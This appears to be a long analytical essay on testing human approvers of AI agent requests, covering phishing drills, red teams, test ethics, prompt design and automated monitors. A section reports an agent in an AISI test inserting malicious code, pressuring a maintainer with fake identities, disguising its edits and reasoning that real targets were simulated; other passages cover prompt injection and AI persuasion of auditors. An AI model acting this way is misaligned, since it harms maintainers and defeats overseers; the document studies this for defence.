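Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and they describe this as a 70% reduction in risk. At the logistics company, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, although half the workforce got no training and the trained half did worse. Most people who click on one email in eight or ten would not click on another even without training.

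The results for new employees are harder to dismiss. During hiring periods they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. All of them had passed an introductory security course before they got access to company systems, so experience with drills may protect people in a way that a course does not. Another possible explanation is that new employees don't yet know what a normal email from the personnel department looks like, which they would learn without drills.

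Older studies often found larger benefits. Ho and colleagues note that many took place in laboratories, where volunteers spent several minutes on the lesson and then took a quiz or sorted emails. Someone can learn to spot phishing when asked to look for it and still miss it when busy with other work. Several workplace studies tracked a falling click rate but had no untrained group for comparison, so they are open to the same objection as the European study.

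Attention to the lesson could therefore explain part of the disagreement. Hospital staff who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others who were offered one. People who completed a static page showed no such advantage, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped, and that the difference wasn't just due to more conscientious people finishing it. Making everyone finish the lesson might not extend the benefit, though. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment by Lain's group in which compulsory training worked no better than voluntary training. In the same experiment, an email warning of consequences worked as well as a lesson, so a reminder that phishing exists may provide most of the benefit.

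### Why one report can be enough

A click rate treats each employee as a separate gate. Against an email sent to many people, employees also work as a group, because one report can lead the security team to delete every copy. If each of n recipients has an independent probability r of reporting the email, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 50 people receive a phishing email and each independently has a 6% chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. A workforce can therefore usually detect an attack even when 94% of people fail to report it.

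The calculation overstates the chance that someone will report a convincing email. At the logistics company, each message drew between 832 and 2,538 reports, or about 6% to 17% of recipients. Suppose half of all phishing emails have a report rate of 11% and the other half have a rate of 1%. The average is still 6%, but the probability of at least one report among 50 recipients falls to about 70%, because the convincing emails often go unreported. Reporting also offers little protection when an attack targets only a few people. With five recipients and a 6% report rate, the chance of at least one report is 27%.

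*Reports against clicks*

The report also has to arrive in time. If people took as long to report as to click, the chance that a report came first would be the number of reports divided by the total number of reports and clicks. At the financial technology company, where employees reported 9.6% of emails and clicked on 10.4%, that would be 48%. The first report actually came before the first click for 9 of the 17 templates that received both (53%). At the university, where clicks were more than twice as common as reports, the formula gives 31%.

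A report that arrives after the first click can still prevent later clicks. At the financial technology company, the median report took 21 minutes. At the logistics company, about 10% of reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would bring 8 to 25 reports, with one very likely in the first five minutes. Their figures support "very likely" only at the upper end of that range, because the chance of at least one report within five minutes is 93% with 25 reports but 57% with eight. The chance of a report within half an hour is at least 94% in either case.

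*Handling the reports*

Someone also has to sort the reports. Of the emails that employees at the logistics company reported, 68% were malicious, or 79% counting spam. The system served 21,000 people, and software assessed the reported emails first, so the IT staff had to assess about 1.5 a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months they reported 918 real phishing emails, which the researchers used to find 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

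Lain and colleagues also found that people thanked for a correct report went on to report more. This comparison has a problem like the one with training after a click. Everyone in the thanked group had already made at least one correct report, while the other group included people who had reported only harmless emails. Frequent reporters were more likely to qualify for thanks.

Training seems to have had little effect on reporting so far. At the financial technology company, trained employees reported 9.7% of emails and untrained employees 8.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. A drill programme that publishes only its click rate leaves out the behaviour that may protect the organisation most. It should also publish the report rate for each message and the time of the first report.

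### From the inbox to the approval prompt

A 12% click rate in a phishing drill does not mean that approvers would catch 88% of bad permission requests. The large majority of employees in a drill neither click nor report the email, and ignoring it usually does no harm. An approver has to decide on every request, and ignoring one holds up the work. This puts approvers under constant pressure to answer, and it is easiest for them to say yes.

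Drills also include no harmless emails for comparison, so they can't provide a false alarm rate or d′. The logistics company could judge how accurate its employees' reports were only because it checked the ordinary emails they had reported.

The protection from having many recipients mostly disappears too. A permission prompt normally goes to one developer, and if that developer approves deleting a database, a colleague's good judgement 21 minutes later won't restore it. But some attacks on agents resemble mass phishing. If an attacker hides instructions in a document that 50 developers' agents read, all 50 developers may see similar requests. Suppose the requests arrive one at a time, each developer has a 13.6% chance of refusing, the rate among Anthropic's testers, and the first refusal immediately blocks all later requests of the same kind. On average, (1 − 0.136) / 0.136, or about six,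 developers will approve the request before someone refuses it. That is far fewer than the 43 approvals expected if everyone decides alone, but even six may be too many. Blocking later requests also requires a button that sends the refusal to the security team, because clicking "no" without reporting it protects only that developer's machine.

The lesson about difficulty carries over most directly. If a team plants easy requests one month and subtle ones the next, its approvers' catch rate will fall even if they are just as careful as before. The Phish Scale can't rate permission prompts as it stands because most of its cues concern how emails look, but its idea of premise alignment does apply to them. The request to send report.csv to the auditor was hard to refuse because it matched the user's task so well, and testers could rate planted requests on how closely they match the work in progress.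 Testers would need to check those ratings against real decisions before relying on them.

At an approval gate, as in phishing drills, training people after a mistake can make it hard to measure the training's effect. If every approver who misses a planted request gets a lesson, their later results will reflect both the lesson and whatever made them miss the request. Testers can avoid this by randomly choosing which of those approvers get the lesson immediately and which get it after the next planted request. Both groups will have made the same mistake, so the difference between their next catch rates will estimate the lesson's effect.

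## Red teams that target the approver

A red team is a group with permission to attack an organisation and report what worked. An organisation can use one to test how well its approval gate resists a persistent attacker, who will try another message, a different person or the telephone if the first message fails. A phishing drill doesn't test this, because it only sends a prepared message to a list of people and counts the responses.

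The red team looks for the weakest person, moment and channel (the screen, inbox or phone line through which a request arrives). It might discover that new approvers cover the queue alone at weekends, or that people check less when a request arrives outside the usual system. It uses what it learns from a failed attempt to plan the next one. Testers who plant cases in a queue can't adapt like this, because they need every approver to face comparable cases.

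### What a success proves

A red team that gets one dangerous request past an approver has proved that it can be done. But the team's success rate is not an estimate of the approver's everyday reliability, because the team chose where to attack.

Suppose 36 of 40 approvers stop 95% of dangerous requests and the other four stop 50%. If requests reach approvers at random, the group stops 90.5%. A red team that identifies the four weaker approvers and makes three independent attempts against them has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.5³).

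The success rate also depends on how the team spends its time. If nine exploratory attempts fail and the tenth works, the rate is 10%. If the team then repeats the successful attempt nine times and it works each time, the rate rises to 53%, although the gate is no weaker. It is more useful to report how many attempts and days the first success took, what inside knowledge the team had, and whether anybody raised the alarm.

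A red team that fails to get through has shown only that it found no route in the time it had. The rule that no misses in n trials puts the miss rate below about 3/n doesn't apply, because the team's ideas are not a random sample of what attackers might try. The report should therefore describe the attacker that the team imitated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ranks attackers in levels, from people who run tools they don't understand up to states. It advises organisations to specify which level they want to withstand (Archibald and Renaud, 2019, *Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework*).

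Published success stories are a poor guide to how often such tests succeed. Compact, for example, lists bank safes, secure government areas and large data centres among the places that testers have entered. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

### How many people hand over their keys

Researchers can measure how readily people comply by not letting the red team adapt its approach. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. A random half of the employees had received a warning about social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. Of the warned employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

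With roughly 59 people in each group, the 95% interval for the warning's effect runs from about 8 to 43 percentage points, so the warning almost certainly helped, but the size of its effect is unclear. Using 31 visitors made the result less dependent on one unusually persuasive person. Half of the visitors also used a well-known persuasion tactic, which made no significant difference. A red team would have switched to another tactic and probably collected more keys, but it could not have isolated the warning's effect as well.

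People are bad at predicting how they will respond to an attack. *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of Bullée's research from CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in which only 3% expected to give a stranger their office key. A questionnaire asking approvers whether they would fall for an attack is therefore a poor substitute for a test.

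The protection may also wear off quickly. In a second experiment, described by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, callers asked 48 university staff to install software from an untrusted website:

| Warning | Staff who complied |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The researchers report that the one-week group differed significantly from both other groups. But Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better than the test they used, gives p-values of about 0.06 for both comparisons.

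The way the researchers formed the groups is another weakness. They intended to warn two-thirds of the staff, but counted anyone who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned. If the original groups were equal in size, this moved about ten people into the "no warning" row. The people left in the warned groups may have been more attentive to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of the warning. But that difference in attention wouldn't explain why those warned two weeks earlier did no better than the unwarned. So the experiment suggests that the effect of a single warning fades, but it can't show how fast.

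### Rules for an authorised engagement

Deception can do harm even in an authorised test. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that a badly run penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and may lead to lawsuits and lost productivity. They developed two methods meant to reduce the effect on employees and tried them in a series of tests over two years.

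The first safeguard is a written scope, agreed before anyone contacts an approver. For the team of 40 approvers who share a queue of agent requests, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider get a change to shared data approved? |
| Attacker to imitate | Intermediate skill, no account on the company's systems |
| Channels included | The approval queue and the company's own messaging system |
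| Channels excluded | Personal phones, private accounts and people's homes |
| People excluded | Anyone who has opted out, is on leave or is in a dispute with the company; all customers, suppliers and outside contributors |
| Subjects excluded | Health, family, pay and job security |
| Proof of success | A recorded approval for a change to an empty test folder |
| Limits | 15 working days, 60 attempts in total, three per person |
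| Who can stop the test | Any tester, any targeted approver and four named staff |

The exclusions make the test less realistic, since criminals don't respect them. The red team should list any promising route it left alone because of them, so that the organisation can examine it in another way. The people most likely to fail may also opt out, so the report should state how many people opted out.

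Someone with the authority to permit the test has to sign the scope, and anyone who might call the police needs a way to confirm that approval. In September 2019, local authorities in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested employees of the testing firm Coalfire Systems. Rapid7, a security company, attributes the arrests to a misunderstanding about the scope and legitimacy of the work. The authorities did not drop the charges until February 2020.

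*Choosing methods*

Before the test, the team should check every planned method against a written list of ethical principles. Archibald and Renaud built their framework for small businesses this way, gathering techniques from academic research, hackers' own accounts, industry and official bodies, then removing those that failed an ethical review.

*Harmless proof*

The team should stop as soon as it has evidence that the route works. At a permission gate, the recorded approval is enough evidence, so the approved action doesn't need to run. The team doesn't need to collect a real password, read private messages or copy customer data. If it wants to know what an attacker could do after the approval, it can start a separate test from that point, with an approver who knows about the test and approves deliberately.

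*A stop signal*

The testers end an attempt if the approver becomes distressed, is about to interrupt essential work or starts calling outside authorities. They also stop all testing if a real attack begins. A real attacker can claim to be running a test, so the approver should never rely on that claim alone. The approver should be able to check it by calling the security desk on a number they already have.

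*A small informed group*

The four people who know about the test should include someone at the security desk, someone who can stop the work, and someone who can look after staff. At least one of them should be reachable whenever the red team is active. As with planted cases, the group should not include the approvers' own managers.

*Logging*

The team records every attempt, including the ones it abandoned. Each entry gives the time, the channel, what the approver could see, what the approver did and what the team changed next. Without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can tell whether the successful one took an hour or three weeks to find. The team replaces each approver's name with a code, and only one member of the informed group keeps the key.

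*Debriefing*

A tester speaks to each targeted person privately, on the same day if possible. As after a planted case, the tester asks questions before explaining the test. The tester also says who will see the result. People who resisted need a debriefing too, because they may otherwise spend days worrying about an attack that never happened, and because they can explain what made them suspicious.

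*Repair and retest*

Each route the team finds needs a named person to close it and a deadline. The retest has to use cases that this person has not seen. Suppose the team writes 40 variations on a successful request, gives 20 to the people doing the repair and withholds the other 20. If approvers later stop 19 of the first set but only 11 of the second, the repair works mainly on the examples used to design it. The team should also get some time to look for a new route, as a real attacker would.

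An organisation should also measure how well it recovers from successful attacks. Archibald and Renaud distinguish resistance (avoiding an attack) from resilience (coping with one that succeeds). An oversight system that reverses the damage from a bad approval within ten minutes may be safer than one that approves half as many bad requests but takes a week to detect them.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

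In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Without being asked to, it used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

This was the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found in 10 of 122 test runs. The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs the agent was wrongly told that the task had no solution within its scope. One refusal is also too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended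 on human vigilance.

The agent adapted much as a red team would. After someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A test that sends one fixed request and stops at the first refusal would not have covered this behavior.

A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about whether an agent can be trusted to recognise when real people are involved. The researchers recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

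This matters to any organisation that wants to use an AI agent as a red team. A written scope restrains people who fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted, but an agent may reason its way around it. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, and it noticed the incident only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It has since begun building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. A red team could similarly restrict the agent's network to the channels and people in scope, and have a person review each message before an approver sees it.

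*Persuasion as a reason to retest*

An approver who withstood a human red team may not withstand an AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI systems moved ratings by about 13 points, while elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for the topics and could earn bonuses, moved them by 8.3.

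In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

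The experiments don't show how often an AI system could talk an approver into a dangerous action. None of the participants had a duty to refuse, and they had little to lose by changing an opinion or giving up a few pence. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes or less, which is still far longer than most approvers spend on a prompt. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but that hardly matters at a permission gate, because the approver only has to stay persuaded until they click.

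Hackenburg and colleagues list persuasion of the people who audit AI systems as one of the risks. Organisations should therefore repeat a red-team test when the agent that writes the requests changes, or when attackers gain access to a much more persuasive model. They could also test a limit on how much an agent may write in support of its request. The result with the slower AI system suggests such a limit might help, though a short message can still omit a crucial fact.

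### Consent and harm

Someone who agrees to a particular deception will no longer fall for it, so testers have to decide what people can agree to beforehand and who is entitled to agree on their behalf. An employer can authorise a test of its own staff, within limits, but not of anyone else.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed code changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether reviewers would notice. They did not consult their university's ethics board beforehand. After people raised concerns, the board decided that the study was not research on human subjects. In April 2021, another member of the research group sent faulty changes that looked like a further experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, then banned contributions from the whole university.

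Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They said they had kept the flawed changes out of the kernel, so the direct technical risk may have been small. But the maintainers had spent time on an experiment they never agreed to join, and others then spent far more time on the recheck. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission and arranged for one trusted maintainer to block the flawed changes. The ethics board's ruling was no substitute for these steps, because the maintainers were being tested whether or not the rules counted them as subjects.

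A test can also harm people who were never its targets. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent a phishing drill announcing a case of Ebola on campus. The university had to tell people there was no such case, and apologised for causing panic and possibly undermining trust in public health messages. People forward frightening news to friends and family, who never see the debriefing. A less alarming message can test the same decision, even though an attacker might well exploit a health scare. Rozema and Davis avoided upsetting topics and still fooled many people.

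*Should testers announce the drill?*

Some security specialists want to end surprise tests altogether. Matt Linton of Google made this case in 2024, comparing phishing tests with fire drills, which teach people where the exits are without filling the building with smoke. An announced drill lets approvers practise refusing and reporting a bad request without being deceived, and it causes less resentment. It also shows whether the approver can find the report button, whether the security desk answers, and how long it takes to reverse an approval.

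The main objection to announcing a test is that a warning changes the result. In the experiment with office keys, 37% of warned employees complied, compared with 62.5% of those who were not warned. An announced test can therefore show how well approvers perform when they expect an attack, but it will probably overstate their performance on an ordinary day. A poor result is still informative. If approvers miss a dangerous request during an announced test, distraction and surprise are unlikely explanations, and the request itself may obscure the facts they need.

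Testers can combine the two approaches by announcing the programme, explaining what it may involve and letting people opt out, but keeping the dates secret and waiting before they start. If warnings fade as quickly as the telephone experiment suggests, waiting a month would remove much of the distortion. That experiment was small, so it would be worth testing some approvers early and others late to see whether the delay makes a difference. A general notice may also have less effect than a leaflet on how to recognise a scam.

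*Why individual scores should not lead to punishment*

Some organisations treat a failed test as misconduct. In *Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests*, a security practitioner recalls seeing employers formally reprimand people who clicked on targeted phishing emails, or revoke their privileges. One employee was scolded publicly at a company meeting. The practitioner argues that organisations should leave social engineering out of penetration tests because attacks on people feel personal in a way that attacks on systems do not.

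Ending the tests would remove the harm, but an organisation that depends on human approval has few other ways to learn how an adaptive attacker would get past it. The case for keeping the tests and dropping the punishments is stronger.

A few attempts provide very little evidence about any one approver. Suppose all 40 approvers are equally good, each stopping 90% of the red team's requests, and each faces three. About 11 of them will fail at least once by chance. An approver who stops only 70% has a 34% chance of stopping all three. Comparing approvers is even less fair if the team targeted some of them, as it may have, because they were new, tired or alone on a shift. Those are failures of training and staffing, which the approver usually doesn't control.

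Punishment also gives approvers reasons to weaken the gate. An approver who realises a minute too late that a request was dangerous is the organisation's best chance of stopping the damage, but may keep quiet if admitting a mistake leads to a reprimand. Others may refuse anything unfamiliar to protect their record. That would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and colleagues would start looking for ways around the gate.

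Managers should therefore see results by shift, type of request and channel, without approvers' names. An approver who needs help can get it privately from the person who ran the debriefing. If an approver deliberately bypasses the approval step or lets a colleague use their login, managers can deal with that under ordinary workplace rules, using evidence that doesn't depend on whether the red team fooled the approver.

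## Testing whether a change to the gate helps

A red team's findings usually lead to a repair, such as a clearer prompt, an extra confirmation step or an automatic filter. To see whether it works, testers have to compare the new gate with the old one, because a good catch rate measured only after the change might be due to easier cases or more careful approvers.

### Comparing two versions

A comparison could go like this:

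1. Testers assign approvers at random to the old or the new version, and keep each person on one version so that nobody carries over what they learned from the other.
2. Both groups get the same seeded cases, mixed in with the same harmless requests.
3. Testers record the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the time people spend on each kind of request.
4. Before seeing any results, the organisation decides how big a gain would justify the change, and how many extra refusals and how much delay it will accept.
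5. Some approvers stay on the old version for several more weeks. Testers then repeat the comparison with fresh cases.

A catch rate on its own can make a useless change look good. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people hired to review online games reached a website that seemed to ask for extra permissions. Some saw a request to store a cookie, and others saw a request for access to every file on the computer. With an ordinary prompt, 49% refused file access and 43% refused the cookie. When the prompt highlighted the permission and disabled the "yes" option for ten seconds, those rates were 81% and 76%. The catch rate had risen by 32 percentage points, but d′ was still about 0.2. The delay seems to have put people off saying yes to anything, although only about 35 people saw each of the delayed requests.

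The follow-up matters because a change may work at first only because people notice anything new. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested ways to interrupt endless scrolling on video apps in a seven-day field study with 104 people. A pop-up worked at first but quickly lost its effect, so anyone who stopped testing after the first day would have recommended it.

Comparisons also need more people than most studies have. If each person sees one dangerous request, the number needed for each version is roughly

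n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes about 167 people per version, and a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560.

### Prompts that force attention to one fact

In a larger experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 2,277 people saw what looked like a request to install software. The publisher's name was either Microsoft or a misspelt imitation, "Miicr0s0ft". With the ordinary prompt, 61% installed the imitation and 63% the genuine program, so people barely distinguished between them. When they had to retype the publisher's name before installing, 32% installed the imitation and 60% the genuine program. With retyping, d′ was about 0.7, while false alarms, where people didn't install the genuine program,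 rose only from 37% to 40%.

Printing the name in yellow on black did almost as well, at 39% and 65%, without delaying anyone. But these people were seeing the prompt for the first time. In another experiment, participants dismissed the same box repeatedly until its text changed to tell them to press "no". At most 20% of those with the ordinary or yellow-on-black text obeyed the first time, compared with 44% to 74% of those whose prompt made them wait or do something first. An organisation that tested only new participants might have chosen the coloured text, which most people ignore once they are used to the prompt.

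In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues later varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third under heavy repetition. Heavy repetition made no difference with the two designs that required people to retype the text or move the mouse across it. Moving the mouse is more practical because the median time fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under five with practice, whereas retyping stayed slow.

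Participants in the repetition experiments lost nothing by making a mistake, so *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested a financial incentive. Its 1,236 participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a warning and lost the whole bonus if they ignored one that mattered. The prospect of a loss made people more careful, but repetition and the design of the prompt still affected their decisions. However, the participants had no other work to distract them from the prompts.

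At a permission gate, the approver might have to select the recipient of a file before the "approve" button works. This helps only if the designer knows which fact will reveal the danger. In the invoice example, the recipient and the file name were both ordinary, so the approver could have typed out both without learning that the file contained raw data.

Designers can also vary a prompt's appearance so that people don't get used to it. Busse and colleagues report that a week-long study confirmed an earlier brain-scan finding that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance changes. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers behind that work, recommends small but noticeable changes, according to CIO (2017). Testers should still measure catches and false alarms over several weeks.

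People may also become safer without understanding more. Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* describes Google's attempt to make Chrome's warnings about unverified websites easier to understand. The redesign improved people's behaviour more than their understanding. That is a good result for a browser, where people usually lose little by leaving a site, but a less good one for a permission gate, where needless refusals hold up work.

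### Showing approvers what the agent has done

Between the conventional prompt and the redesigned one, Hossain and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions, each with another 20 people:

| Version of the prompt | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
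| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The last two versions contain identical information, so any difference in their effect comes from how the prompt arranges it. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the better arrangement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 455 independent decisions on dangerous requests per version, by the formula above. This study had 120, and they were not independent.

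The case for showing the facts at all is stronger, although people take longer to decide. The new arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 out of 30 with either version.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent's finished work. The agent browsed the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The standard display listed every step with screenshots. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence.

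Twelve people used both displays, judging four answers with each. They were right about 35 of 48 answers with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few people, this rise in confidence was the only difference whose 95% interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly.

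In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's stated confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence prompt than with the log. The source of the summaries may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues based theirs on a separate record of what the agent had done, whereas the checklist in the web-browsing study relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Tests of a summary should therefore include cases where the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct summaries, and they name testing incorrect ones as a necessary next study.

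### Making people judge before they see the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. It might hide the suggestion until they have given their own answer, or make them wait for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported the best-known positive result. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, based on data from 199 people:

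| | When the AI was wrong | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 57% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing function were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. That gap may be chance, but it would also be expected if forcing functions worked partly by making people warier of the AI in general.

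Forcing people to answer before seeing an AI's advice didn't help in a trial published in November 2026 (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers randomly assigned 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to two groups of 24. Everyone classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. One group saw the advice first. The other group listened, gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

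The researchers told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the two groups did about equally well over the whole trial and the gap in the last block is uncertain. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial showed no sign that judging first helped,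 though a trial this small could have missed a modest benefit.

The answers physicians gave before seeing the advice suggest why. In the judge-first group, these were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the physicians must have abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgement also dropped, and faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all the physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

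The results partly agree. In both studies, wrong advice made people do worse than they could alone, even after a forcing step. The comparisons differ because people choosing ingredients could ignore the picture once they had a suggestion, whereas physicians who saw the advice first still had to listen to the heart. The medical AI also came with an impressive accuracy figure, and it failed completely at the end instead of making occasional mistakes throughout.

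Other studies also have mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from asking 214 people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, but users thought it more helpful, so a team that chose between the two by surveying its approvers would have picked the less effective one. Asking both kinds of question may have been worse than asking one.

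The warning experiments support designing a permission gate so that people have to handle a fact they would otherwise overlook. There is weaker evidence that making an independent judgement first will protect them from a persuasive machine. Approvers also have less opportunity to make such a judgement about an agent's request, because they can't assess an action before learning what the agent proposes to do.

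### Choosing between repair and replacement

If a change doesn't help enough, the organisation can try another, send the approver fewer and better-chosen cases, add an automated check, or stop relying on the approver. The choice depends on why approvers miss dangerous requests.

Repairing the gate is the natural choice when approvers decide well given the right facts but the live prompt omits or buries those facts. If they still decide badly with a clear prompt and plenty of time, further redesign is unlikely to be enough.

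Sending approvers fewer cases makes sense when they do well early in a session and worse later. Turan's simulations suggested that this helps somewhat, but only a little if approvers are unreliable to begin with. Which cases the approver sees matters more. In an audit, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 dangerous actions, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also flagged five of 120 harmless actions and couldn't judge two. If it blocked what it flagged and passed only the uncertain cases to a person, that person would see 8 of the 240 actions. If the person caught 76% of the six uncertain dangerous actions, the person and the monitor together would stop about 93% of all the dangerous actions.

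In a queue of 2,000 requests a day, nearly all harmless, a monitor with the same rates would send about 33 to the approver and wrongly block about 83, so people would need a way to appeal. These rates come from scripted tests, and live work could produce many more uncertain cases, especially if the monitor's records have gaps.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards that help with the last choice. Oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, when the AI was working well, the physicians scored 81% with an AI that was 90% accurate, so they failed the first standard and the AI would have done better alone. They failed the second standard later, when the AI had deteriorated and they would have done better without it.

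An organisation can't rely on approvers to notice when that point has come, since most of the physicians didn't. Somebody else has to keep testing the automated part against cases with known answers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price. Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Price argues that systems which depend less on overstretched clinicians could widen access to care.

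*Anthropic's choice*

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it stopped relying on the user to approve most actions. Its paid testers had caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Before the change, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic then gave the automatic check more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

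Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that fall comes from attacks Anthropic used to make the repair, so the unseen set is better evidence. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8% of them. Anthropic warns that neither rate applies to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new version blocks more legitimate actions.

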